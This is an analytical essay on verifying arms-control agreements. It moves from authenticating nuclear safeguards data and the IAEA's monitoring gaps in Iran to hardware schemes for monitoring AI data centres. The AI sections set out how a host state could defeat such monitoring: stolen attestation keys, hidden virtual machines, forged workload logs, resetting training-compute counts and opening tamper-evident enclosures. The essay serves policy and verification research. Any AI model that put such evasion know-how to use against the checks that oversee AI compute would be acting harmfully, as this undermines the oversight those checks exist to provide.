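The junction box protects data only from the point where it joins the cable. At Springfields, the scale sent its measurements continuously to a weighing terminal, which passed on a reading only when the factory's system requested one. The box was on the terminal's output, at a point the operator and the project team had agreed on.

Suppose the operator set the terminal to report 1 per cent less than the true weight. The cylinder in the earlier example would appear to weigh 2,871 kilograms on arrival and 643.5 on departure. Its apparent contents would fall from 2,250 to 2,227.5 kilograms, leaving 22.5 kilograms unaccounted for. The box would sign both false weights, and they would match the operator's records. The operator could also put a cylinder on the scale without requesting a reading from the terminal, and then there would be nothing to copy.

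Branching closer to the sensor reduces this danger. Ross and colleagues would ideally run the authentication software on the processor that takes the measurement. As a compromise, they accepted a connection to the instrument's data port through a short, protected cable. In the longer term, they wanted manufacturers to build authentication into the instruments. Built-in authentication would stop someone from altering a reading after the sensor had made it, but not from distorting the measurement itself, for example by propping up one corner of a scale.

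EDAS's developers therefore present it as an addition to the inspectors' own equipment. Thomas and Hymel (2016), in *AS41*, call it "a valuable complement to independent safeguards instrumentation" that is useful for explaining anomalies and serving as a backup. For example, if an inspector's camera fails for a day, the copied barcodes can show which cylinders passed through that day.

Branching also makes it harder to alter past records. Once the inspectorate has a signed copy of Monday's weighings, an operator who discovers a loss on Friday can no longer change the records to hide it. But if the operator plans a theft in advance, they can still falsify the weight before the box copies it. To catch that, inspectors need to weigh some cylinders on their own scale, or put known weights on the operator's scale and check the reading.

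### Current practice

Branching without a dedicated security device is already in use at Rokkasho, but EDAS has been slow to spread. In late 2016 a commercial vendor was evaluating it under a test licence. Finch and colleagues listed it among the existing options in 2019 but cited only one field test, at the Springfields factory. Britain has since left Euratom, so Euratom's inspectors no longer cover the factory.

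Finch and colleagues thought the best opportunity for sharing was at plants that seal spent fuel into canisters for permanent burial. The operator's cranes and transport vehicles already record the weight and movement of each load, and operators are unlikely to consider this information secret. Accurate records are particularly valuable here because nobody can measure the fuel again after burial. In mid-2025, the IAEA was still preparing safeguards for such plants, including changes it could request while the plants were being designed.

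Joint use remains central to the IAEA's plans for J-MOX, a plant next to the Rokkasho site that will turn plutonium and uranium powder into reactor fuel. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and over 50 cameras. The IAEA, the Japanese authority and the operator will each own and maintain some of this equipment.

The partners have tried to avoid repeating the late and costly changes at Rokkasho. Since 2006, a joint technical committee has reviewed the requirements, designs, test plans and results for shared equipment, and each stage needs its approval before the next can begin. This gives the IAEA a say before anyone builds the instruments, though it falls short of the independent equipment that Ehinger and Johnson recommended.

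The operator will own a system that measures the plutonium left inside the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff and machines handle the powder. The IAEA wants to use the system's signals, but in 2024 it had yet to determine how to split them securely and authenticate the data, one of the hardest questions in sharing instruments. Los Alamos is developing the system under contract to the operator, and the IAEA has asked for American support to work with the laboratory on a cheaper method that still leaves the agency in control of authentication. If they do not find one before the operator installs the detectors, the IAEA may again have to choose between an expensive retrofit and separate instruments.

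## What follows when a check fails or data stop

Signatures, enclosures and comparisons between instruments reveal tampering but do not prevent it, since nothing inside a sealed camera can stop a host from carrying it out of the building. Their value depends on what the monitor and other states do next. That differs for these four events:

| Event | Possible innocent causes | State of the readings | What could settle the matter |
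|---|---|---|---|
| A signature fails | Wrong certificate, damaged transmission | Unusable as received, though the sensor may hold a good copy | The stored copy |
| An enclosure raises an alarm | Rough handling, a failing detector | Earlier readings stay valid, but the sensor may have destroyed its key | Examination of the housing |
| Data stop arriving | Broken cable, power cut, worn-out part | Missing, unless somebody recovers a stored copy | The stored copy, other sensors |
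| The host refuses to hand data over | No fault, though the host may give legal or security reasons | Possibly complete and authentic, but out of reach | A decision by the host |

A failed signature shows only that something changed. If the station has kept a copy, the monitor can compare it with the rejected block. A single wrong bit suggests noise on the line, while ten seconds of strong ground motion replaced by quiet suggests that somebody edited the data. If nobody recovers the copy, the record has a gap, because the test-ban data centre does not use unverified data to detect events.

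### Four hundred alarms a year

If an agreement covered 2,000 sensors and each had one unexplained fault every five years, the monitor would receive 400 alarms a year, about eight a week. If the host made one real attempt to tamper that year, the monitor would have to recognise it among 401 alarms.

Suppose there are 400 innocent faults and one case of tampering a year. If investigations recognise tampering 90 per cent of the time and wrongly blame the host for 5 per cent of innocent faults, they would produce 20 false accusations a year, and only about one accusation in 23 would be correct.

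Simultaneous failures at one site can help distinguish tampering from ordinary faults. If the sensors are spread over 200 sites with ten at each, two independent faults will occur at the same site on the same day about once a year, but three will do so only about once in 700 years. Three failures at a site in one day therefore justify a visit, unless a power cut or a lightning strike explains them all. This method won't detect tampering by a host that needs to disable only one sensor.

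A host state can also hide a few deliberate failures among the ordinary ones. A network of 100 sensors would have 20 faults in an average year and 29 or more in about one year in 30, so five extra faults would attract little attention. The same five would stand out if the average were two faults a year.

A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or an error in the monitor's software, Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. The system deters less if the host can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the monitor treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look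 like and what causes them.

### Making malfunction a poor excuse

The parties can also agree on equipment and rules that leave fewer faults unexplained. If stations store their data locally, as Sandia recommended for test-ban stations, the host cannot blame a broken cable for missing data. A camera that saves a 200-kilobyte picture every ten seconds needs only about 630 gigabytes a year, so storage for a long dispute is cheap. With backup power, the host cannot blame a blackout either, for as long as the battery lasts.

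A second sensor with its own power and storage helps most. Doubling all 2,000 sensors would double the individual faults to 800 a year, but the monitor would lose data only when both sensors in a pair were down together. If faults are independent, that would happen about three times a year with repairs that take a week, and about 40 times with repairs that take 90 days. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for repairs as well as pay for spares.

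The repair rules could require the host to leave a broken sensor where it is, admit inspectors within a fixed number of days, and stop the monitored activity until a replacement is working. If the monitor conceals a failure from the operator, as the IAEA prefers for seals, the stoppage has to wait until inspectors arrive. Stopping the activity removes most of the benefit of breaking a sensor, but it also penalises an honest host for bad luck. That penalty is easier to accept for three double failures a year than for 400 single ones.

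### Recordings that stayed in Iran

The IAEA had some agreed rules of this kind in Iran but could not enforce them. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's programme and gave the agency extra cameras and instruments there. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports to the agency's board, describes the compromise that followed. The equipment would keep running, but the recordings would stay in Iran. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency would use them to recover its "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of what had happened since it last checked. Until then, inspectors could not use the recordings, even if they were authentic.

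The arrangement was for three months, and the two sides extended it by one month. After it ran out on 24 June 2021, Iran did not say officially whether it would continue, and the IAEA had only informal indications that the cameras were still recording. Under the agency's rules, equipment that does not regularly transmit data to Vienna needs servicing at least every three months. Inspectors have to replace memory cards and batteries, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2021) explains. That limit passed around 24 August. A host that does not answer the agency's letters can therefore delay servicing until the equipment stops recording, which leaves data missing rather than withheld.

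In September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would remain in Iran under both Iranian and IAEA seals. The seals guarded against the IAEA viewing the recordings early and Iran altering them. According to a second IAEA report that month, inspectors did the work at every site except a workshop at Karaj.

### The missing recording at Karaj

The Karaj workshop, which made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was apparently sabotaged on 23 June 2021. Iran blames Israel. Iran then took down the IAEA's four cameras. The agency asked to see them in July and August, and inspectors saw them on 4 September, 73 days after the incident. They found one camera destroyed, one badly damaged and two apparently intact. They recovered storage media from three, but the destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were not among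 its remains.

An unnamed Iranian official said the sabotage had destroyed the camera's storage device, according to Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency doubted that the device had simply vanished, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Both accounts are compatible with what the inspectors saw. If they had examined the undisturbed room the next day, they could at least have searched it for fragments.

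Iran was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, according to an October letter quoted in Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. Grossi rejected the idea and offered to let Iran inspect the cameras with IAEA officials present.

The IAEA had insisted that new cameras be running before the workshop resumed production, but on 26 September Iran turned IAEA inspectors away. The cameras were not installed until December, and the agency could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

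Sending the pictures abroad as the cameras took them would have preserved the record up to the moment of the attack. If Iran did not want the IAEA to see them, the cameras could have encrypted them so that neither side could decrypt them alone. Iran could still have withheld its part of the key, but that would have been an open refusal, with no dispute about a missing memory card. Cankaya's design for AI data centres does not allow sending recordings abroad, because confidential data never leave the site, even encrypted. The monitor holds only signed hashes, which can prove that a recording is genuine but cannot replace a lost one.

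### Why a gap can be permanent

In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove all the equipment installed under the 2015 deal. Inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow monitor at a heavy-water plant, and stored everything on site under the agency's seals. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that the removal did not include around 40 cameras required by Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement.

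In its June 2022 report in the series, the IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. Twelve weeks later, in its September report, it warned that even with complete and accurate recordings from before the removal, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water.

A stock is a running total, so a gap in monitoring leaves its size uncertain. Suppose inspectors know that a workshop had made 5,000 centrifuge rotors when the cameras were removed, and that it can make ten a day. After 12 weeks the total could be anything from 5,000 to 5,840, and perfect recordings from before and after the gap would not narrow that range. Inspectors can count the rotors they are shown, but they cannot rule out others that way. Uranium in a declared store is easier to account for, because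 they can measure it again and compare the result with the last verified amount.

In May 2025, before Iran's nuclear sites were bombed, the IAEA (2025) concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about the country's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

### After the attacks

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA reported in September 2025 that it had also lost continuity of knowledge about the enriched uranium. The attacks damaged several sites where the agency had stored its dismantled equipment, so some of the sealed recordings may no longer exist.

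Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November. In February 2026 Iran called normal safeguards "materially impracticable", and at the end of that month the United States and Israel attacked the country again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that by June the agency had access only to the Bushehr power plant and could not say how large the uranium stockpile was or where it was. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but such images do not show what a vehicle is carrying.

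The parties disagree about who is responsible. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has a point about the first interruption, which the 2025 attacks caused. But the attacks do not explain why the agency also lacked access to ten declared facilities that they had left untouched.

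### From an alarm to a finding

Cankaya argues that the parties should agree beforehand on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the one before, that reliably ends by attributing the anomaly to technical error or malice. The paper leaves the steps open and asks specialists in weapons inspection to suggest them. They might look like this:

1. Within hours, the monitor requests the stored copy and compares other sensors at the site.
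2. Within days, the host explains the fault and provides its maintenance and power records.
3. Inspectors visit, install a spare and seal the faulty unit. Both sides then examine it together.
4. If the cause is still unclear, the monitor may inspect the activity that the sensor was watching.
5. A body of member states decides what to conclude. If the host has refused a step or missed a deadline, that counts against it.

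Repeated examination makes false accusations much rarer. In the example with 400 innocent faults, three independent examinations in a row with the same error rates would wrongly blame a host about once in 20 years. They would also clear 27 per cent of real tampering attempts, because a cheat would need to fool only one of them.

The damage at Karaj was apparently malicious, but a third party may have caused it. An enemy of the host might even break a sensor to make the host look guilty. Neither of Cankaya's two possible endings covers this case, so the procedure needs a third finding, sabotage by outsiders, and rules on what the host must still do afterwards. The host could at least preserve the debris and admit inspectors quickly, whoever caused the damage.

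### Deterring a host that has to stay hidden

A monitor may not need to catch every attempt. Cankaya borrows the term "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for one that will cheat only if it expects to remain undiscovered. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the chance of going undetected, multiplied by the gain. If the loss from exposure would be nine times the gain from successful cheating, any chance of exposure above 10 per cent is enough to make cheating a bad bet for the host.

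Repeated cheating raises the risk of being caught, as does tampering in many places. A 5 per cent risk per attempt becomes a 92 per cent risk of being caught at least once in 50 attempts. Random audits of AI workloads rely on the same effect.

The host cares about the consequences of detection, and an alarm alone may have none. Suppose a tampering attempt has a 30 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, investigators correctly blame the host after one alarm in five, and other states act on half of those findings. The chance of punishment is then 3 per cent, too low to deter the host in the example. If investigators correctly blamed the host after four alarms in five, the chance would rise to 12 per cent without any new sensors.

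Cankaya adds that a cheat must both shut down the monitoring hardware and forge plausible output, or the monitor will notice that data are missing. This deters the host only if it faces consequences for missing data. The IAEA noticed the missing recording at Karaj but could not establish what had happened to it.

### A host that refuses openly

The argument about covert cheating is much weaker against a host willing to refuse in public. From May 2019, Iran reduced its compliance with the 2015 deal step by step and announced major steps in advance. It remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in November 2026 it still professed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports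 that members of its parliament were meanwhile debating whether to leave the treaty.

Refusing to cooperate while remaining in the treaty may suit a host state better than secretly cheating or withdrawing. The host doesn't have to forge data, and it can promise to return to compliance whenever pressure grows.

A treaty can respond by making the host bear the consequences of missing data, whatever the cause. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement and that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had been diverted. The second finding requires no proof of tampering. A rule that needs no such proof prevents a host from blaming malfunctions indefinitely, but it would also reward a rival that sabotaged the host's sensors. The board's finding also did not recover the missing information.

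When a host openly refuses to cooperate, the sensors are still useful for the warning they give and the last figures they recorded. If a forbidden project takes a year and other states need four months to respond, they can tolerate eight months of uncertainty before acting. If the project takes two months, even an immediate warning comes too late. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but by November 2026 Iran's stock had gone unchecked for 17 months. The agency's latest estimate of that stock, as of 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms.

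## Applying the methods to AI data centres

An AI agreement would cover far more devices than the IAEA's 1,400 or so cameras. Training a single leading AI model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, and one state may own many times that number. Baker and colleagues divide the monitor's work into checking that the host's declared uses of AI chips are accurate and allowed, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. At known sites, the monitor could use these readings:

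| Reading | What it could show | What authentication requires |
|---|---|---|
| Power, cooling and other analogue measurements | Roughly how much computing a site did and, with fast sampling, what kind | Signed readings, enclosed sensors and cables, a search for supplies that bypass the meter |
| Traffic copied by network taps | Which chips worked together, and on what data | A tap on every relevant link, and somewhere to analyse secret data without releasing them |
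| Cameras and access logs | Who opened a cabinet or moved a chip | Much the same protection as the IAEA's cameras |
| Reports from the chips | Which program a chip loaded, how many operations it performed | Confidence in the chip's design, manufacturer, firmware and keys |

Nuclear methods carry over fairly well to meters and cameras. Reports from the chips have no close nuclear parallel, because the chip being inspected produces the evidence. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking these reports with tamper-evident cameras and access logs. A host swapping a chip would then have to falsify the video too.

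Software can already infer what a data centre is doing from power and network measurements. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. At that rate, a site running 10,000 jobs a month would have about 500 of them labelled wrongly. The figure also comes from operators with no reason to hide anything, and Ansari found no systematic test against operators who disguise their training. Researchers have begun collecting data for such tests. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings of an H200 chip's power draw, each five seconds long.

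### What nuclear sensors never had to cope with

AI hardware breaks down often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). If 300 of the interruptions had required someone to open a sealed server, a million chips with the same fault rate would need about 350 openings a day. Each opening would give the host a legitimate reason to handle the hardware, and inspectors could not attend them all.

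The data are also far more valuable than a seismometer's, because the traffic between AI chips can include the model. Barnett estimates that the top freely available models are around 1 terabyte. A modern network card handles up to 100 gigabytes a second, so a tap that secretly sent data out over an equally fast link could copy such a model in about ten seconds. The host therefore has much more to lose from a badly certified device than the operator of a nuclear store.

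Unlike a fuel bundle, a server can be programmed to work out which reading the inspector expects and produce it. A company could declare that 80 per cent of its data centre is answering users' questions while using all of it for one large training run, and its servers could generate logs to match the declaration. The monitor can ask for the declared work and re-run a sample of it on a trusted machine. But the host may have prepared code and data that pass this check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

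### Asking the chip what it ran

The main proposals differ in whose hardware the monitor has to trust. The cheapest choice is the AI chip itself. Many server processors and some AI chips can already set up a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area where a program runs with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The chip can also prove to someone far away which program it loaded, which engineers call attestation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the mechanism. In outline:

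1. When the chip powers on, it hashes the first piece of software.
2. Each piece of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip adds every hash to a protected register.
3. The monitor sends a fresh random number, so that the host cannot replay an old report.
4. The chip signs the register's contents and the random number with a private key unique to that chip.
5. The monitor uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip, then compares the hashes with those of a program it has examined.

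Apple, Google and WhatsApp already offer AI services built this way, so that customers can check that the company cannot read their messages. Gloria Z hopes a treaty could build on these products. The monitor would request the same proof that a customer does, and the approved program could include a rule requiring it to log every job.

This proof has gaps even if nobody tampers with the hardware. A program may behave differently depending on a setting that the operator enters at launch. If the hashes do not cover that setting, a correct report does not show how the program behaved.

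Correct attestation of one program also doesn't show what else the machine is doing. The software that divides a server into virtual machines can start a second one for forbidden work, and neither virtual machine can see the other. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. Diverting 1 per cent of that capacity gives 10^17 operations a second, enough to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 116 days. To detect the diversion, the monitor needs an account of everything the chips did.

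Anyone with access to the manufacturer's certifying key can produce valid reports for any program without having the chip. In an agreement between the United States and China, Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's keys when it checked American data centres, and Washington would have to trust Huawei's when it checked Chinese ones. The test-ban network has the same problem with certificates, but here the certifier is a company in the host's territory.

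A host may also distrust the chip's manufacturer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Even an unfounded suspicion could make a state refuse to rely on a foreign chip's security features.

### Attestation against a state

Engineers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly to keep out other software, and assumed that guards and locked cages would prevent physical tampering. Under a treaty, the party that might tamper with the hardware owns the building. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers have since extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers with Intel processors. They then ran work on Nvidia chips outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's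 attestation. They also attacked the newest version of AMD's TEE.

How useful a stolen key is depends on how the monitor tracks chips. If the monitor keeps a register of all chips and expects a separate report from each, the host needs one stolen key for each chip it wants to hide. At one key a day, one team would need a little over three months to hide 100 chips, the equivalent of the 1 per cent in Gloria Z's example, though a state could employ twenty teams.

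Gloria Z says the biggest problem with TEEs is that their hardware is hard to audit, but sees progress in open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which outsiders can inspect. Petrie and Aarne would use attestation in the meantime, backed by tamper evidence, intelligence agencies and other sensors. That backing seems right, because attestation on today's chips cannot by itself convince one state of another's compliance. Combining attestation with an independent power meter at least forces a cheating state to falsify two records that must agree.

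### A second processor under the same lid

Petrie and Aarne's own proposal, which the British government's research agency ARIA commissioned, moves the trust from the AI chip to a smaller chip beside it. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, consists of a "guarantee processor" that checks what the AI chip is doing and a secure enclosure around both chips. The guarantee processor can be simple and open-source because it needs none of the AI chip's speed or trade secrets. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so the monitor can treat the AI chip as a black box. The easiest place to add the processor to existing machines may be the network card.

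This processor could, for example, count operations. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations. One chip's count reveals little about the total because thousands of chips share a run. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a list of all the chips whose work could have influenced its data, with an operation count for each. When a chip sends data to another, it sends the list too. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for those already there.

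A single running total would count some work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. Keeping a separate entry for each chip avoids this, and a list covering a million chips takes only about 30 megabytes.

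A host could try to reset the operation count by saving a half-trained model and feeding it into a supposedly new run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne would either have an auditor examine outside data or delay its use long enough to make this unattractive. With a three-month delay, splitting a run of 10^27 operations into ten permitted pieces would involve nine waits totalling 27 months.

The enclosure is harder to build than the processor. An IAEA camera fits in a closed metal box, but one of Nvidia's B200 chips gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through without admitting a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a metal foam with no straight path through it, or a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

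They also have to decide how much to enclose. Data leaving the enclosure must be encrypted, and they estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take computing equal to about 3 per cent of an H100's capacity. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11 per cent, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

A box around a whole rack is quicker to design, but something inside it will soon break. At the fault rate assumed for the Llama run, a rack of 72 chips would have about nine faults a year. If a third were permanent, the rack would lose about nine chips in three years. The builder could include spare chips, which would be expensive, or the two sides could meet regularly to open the rack and reseal it.

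Petrie and Aarne counted only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They cannot say what this would cost per device, which is the figure that matters most to a host that would have to open 10,000 enclosures.

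### Rival processors in one box

The guarantee processor again raises the question of who supplies the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that two rival blocs each design and make their own processor to the same specification, an approach close to Simmons's package of separate signing units. All data pass through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ, so a backdoor in one is useless unless the other has a matching one.

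Both sides still have to trust whatever compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with nested enclosures built by different blocs. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it has a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not let one bloc supply the only guarantee processor for the other's chips, because a hidden flaw could let the supplier shut those chips down.

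Using two sets of security hardware might be affordable. If one set adds 5 per cent to the price of a chip, two add about 10 per cent. But as with Simmons's signatures, one broken processor would stop the whole system, and here that means losing the use of an expensive AI chip instead of a seismometer's data. With a third processor, the device could follow the majority if one failed.

### Leaving the AI chip out of it

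Baker and colleagues also describe ways to monitor AI chips without trusting them. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, analogue sensors measure how much work the chips could have done, and a small trusted cluster re-runs samples of the declared work. This equipment could monitor existing chips even if their security is poor, although the strongest taps would require redesigned hardware next to the chip.

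Both sides still have to trust the cluster that re-runs the work. The host has to believe that the cluster will not leak its models, and the monitor has to believe that it will not report false matches. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order". It is still easier than vetting every data centre. The cluster can be kept in a guarded room with no cable to the outside, and inspectors can watch it continuously.

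Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise combine a mutually verified data centre with narrow-purpose hardware. A single-purpose device is easier to check than a general-purpose chip because it has fewer functions among which another could be hidden. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues propose bind the host to a record of a cluster's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues go further by trying to avoid any processor that both sides must trust.

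Scher and Thiergart list a slow cable as one mechanism that needs hardly any trust in chips. They would group perhaps 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow connection to anything else. At 1 megabyte a second, that connection could send 250,000 words or word fragments a second at 4 bytes each, which is plenty for answering users. Training across several groups requires exchanging updates to the model, and one full set for a 1-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to send.

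Inspectors can check a cable's capacity without seeing the host's code. They also have to check for a second cable, just as they would look for a wire bypassing a power meter. A limit on cable capacity will become less effective as developers learn to train models with less communication, so the treaty would have to allow the limit to be lowered.

### Eighty billion transistors

All these proposals depend on at least a few chips that match their designs. Inspectors could check the few thousand transistors in Glaser's 1970s processor under a microscope. An H100 has 80 billion, roughly 20 million times as many, and a hidden switch might need only a few of them. Inspectors would also need the true design to compare the chip against, and the manufacturer regards it as a trade secret. Even if they had the design, Baker and colleagues list automatically checking a scanned chip against it as an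 unsolved problem.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and defences from chip design through manufacture. It concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm, and verification by neutral bodies. In an AI agreement, that would mean examining the guarantee processor or a tap's signing chip much more closely than the AI chips they monitor.

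At the design stage, Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states develop critical parts together and justify every choice to each other. This makes it harder to introduce a weakness deliberately, but some harmful choices look innocent. A state could steer the group towards an enclosure material that is vulnerable to a particular type of laser, and its partners might never notice.

One proposal for the factory is to use equipment that will make only the approved design unless an international official authorises a change. Staff from each bloc would watch production, someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and devices would be assigned to customers at random. Inspectors would also take about one in 1,000 finished devices for thorough testing, which for some would include detailed imaging.

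If a state secretly put 1,000 altered devices into production, this sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100, which is all that Gloria Z's example requires, the chance falls below 10 per cent. Sampling one device in 100 would raise it to 63 per cent again. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises any altered device it receives, which for a modern chip is the weakest part of the plan. Factory oversight also comes too late for chips already in use.

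### How much a broken seal is worth

Ansari argues for the IAEA's standard, under which equipment reveals tampering and states face the consequences, and says nobody should expect absolutely tamper-proof hardware. Petrie and Aarne agree with this standard for checking past behaviour. For guarantees about future behaviour, they think the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can get round the rules, because a host that openly abandons the treaty no longer cares about a broken seal.

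Some proposals for disabling the chip are drastic. Capacitors could burn it out with excess voltage, or a coating of nanothermite could ignite on its surface. The host would have to accept thousands of self-destruct devices in its most valuable buildings. If one device in 1,000 went off by mistake each year, a host with a million chips would lose 1,000 of them annually. It would also wonder whether the monitor had a way to set off the rest.

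Tamper evidence may be enough because, as with seals, a host that has to tamper in many places is likely to be caught. For example, a host might have to open 100 of 10,000 enclosures to run forbidden work. If inspectors examined 200 at random and noticed tampering half the time, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching the host. Johnston's results suggest that inspectors may notice tampering less than half the time.

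Inspectors also have to arrive in time. If they visit once a year, they may find the broken enclosures months after a 116-day training run has finished. With uranium, late inspectors could still search for the material and measure any they found. But the host can copy a finished model onto ordinary disks and deny that it exists, and Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to verify that every copy is gone.

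Tamper evidence is weakest as a defence against theft, because an intruder may need to open only one device to steal a model's weights. The same 200 inspections would have a 2 per cent chance of even including that device's enclosure. The security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) said, in announcing a talk on physical attacks, that an adversary with enough time can extract secrets from a chip while it is running.

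Ansari's standard is therefore reasonable for rules about large amounts of computing, provided that the time between inspections is shorter than the time a violation takes. It does not protect secrets or restrain a state that has decided to leave the treaty.

### What exists so far

Companies have built the parts that customers will pay for. In April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within a single server. At the CES trade show in 2026, the company announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which encrypts every link among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, according to VentureBeat. Large models do not fit on one chip, so this fills an important gap, but the monitor would still depend on Nvidia's keys. Nvidia has also developed software that tracks a chip's location, power use and configuration, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*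 reports. The software is optional, so a host that wants to hide something will not use it.

Hardware made for verification is at a much earlier stage. Petrie and Aarne mentioned a FlexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. The talk at BSides Las Vegas covered a self-destruct response for AI chips that its developers had tested. Destroying the chip is probably easier than deciding when to do it, because the enclosure must detect every intrusion and never be triggered by a technician's mistake. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya was still calling for demonstrations and pilots, and did not know whether the optical signals inside a cluster would need amplifying after a tap had diverted some of the light.

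Most of the estimates below assume a serious effort. The estimates for inspections, slow cables and the first FlexHEG entry come from Scher and Thiergart, and those for the enclosure and new chips come from Petrie and Aarne. The estimate for operation counters comes from Ansari, and the one for taps and sensors comes from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Hardware the monitor has to trust | Readiness |
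|---|---|---|
| Inspections that count and locate chips | Cameras | Could start immediately |
| Slow cables between groups of chips | Cables and cameras | Minor changes to existing technology |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips | Guarantee processor and enclosure | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Tamper-evident enclosure for AI chips | The enclosure | One to three years |
| FlexHEG built into new chips | Guarantee processor, enclosure and chip factory | 3.7 to 7.9 years until these chips displace older ones in leading AI work |
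| Operation counters inside AI chips | The AI chip and its manufacturer | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
| Network taps and analogue sensors | The devices and a trusted cluster | Open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress |

Scher and Thiergart made their two-year estimate in November 2024, and Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, as a plausible idea without a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne expected a full development programme to cost between $10 million and $100 million. None of these timelines begins until someone funds the work. Ansari adds that delay is risky because hardware rules are practical only while a few factories make nearly all advanced chips.

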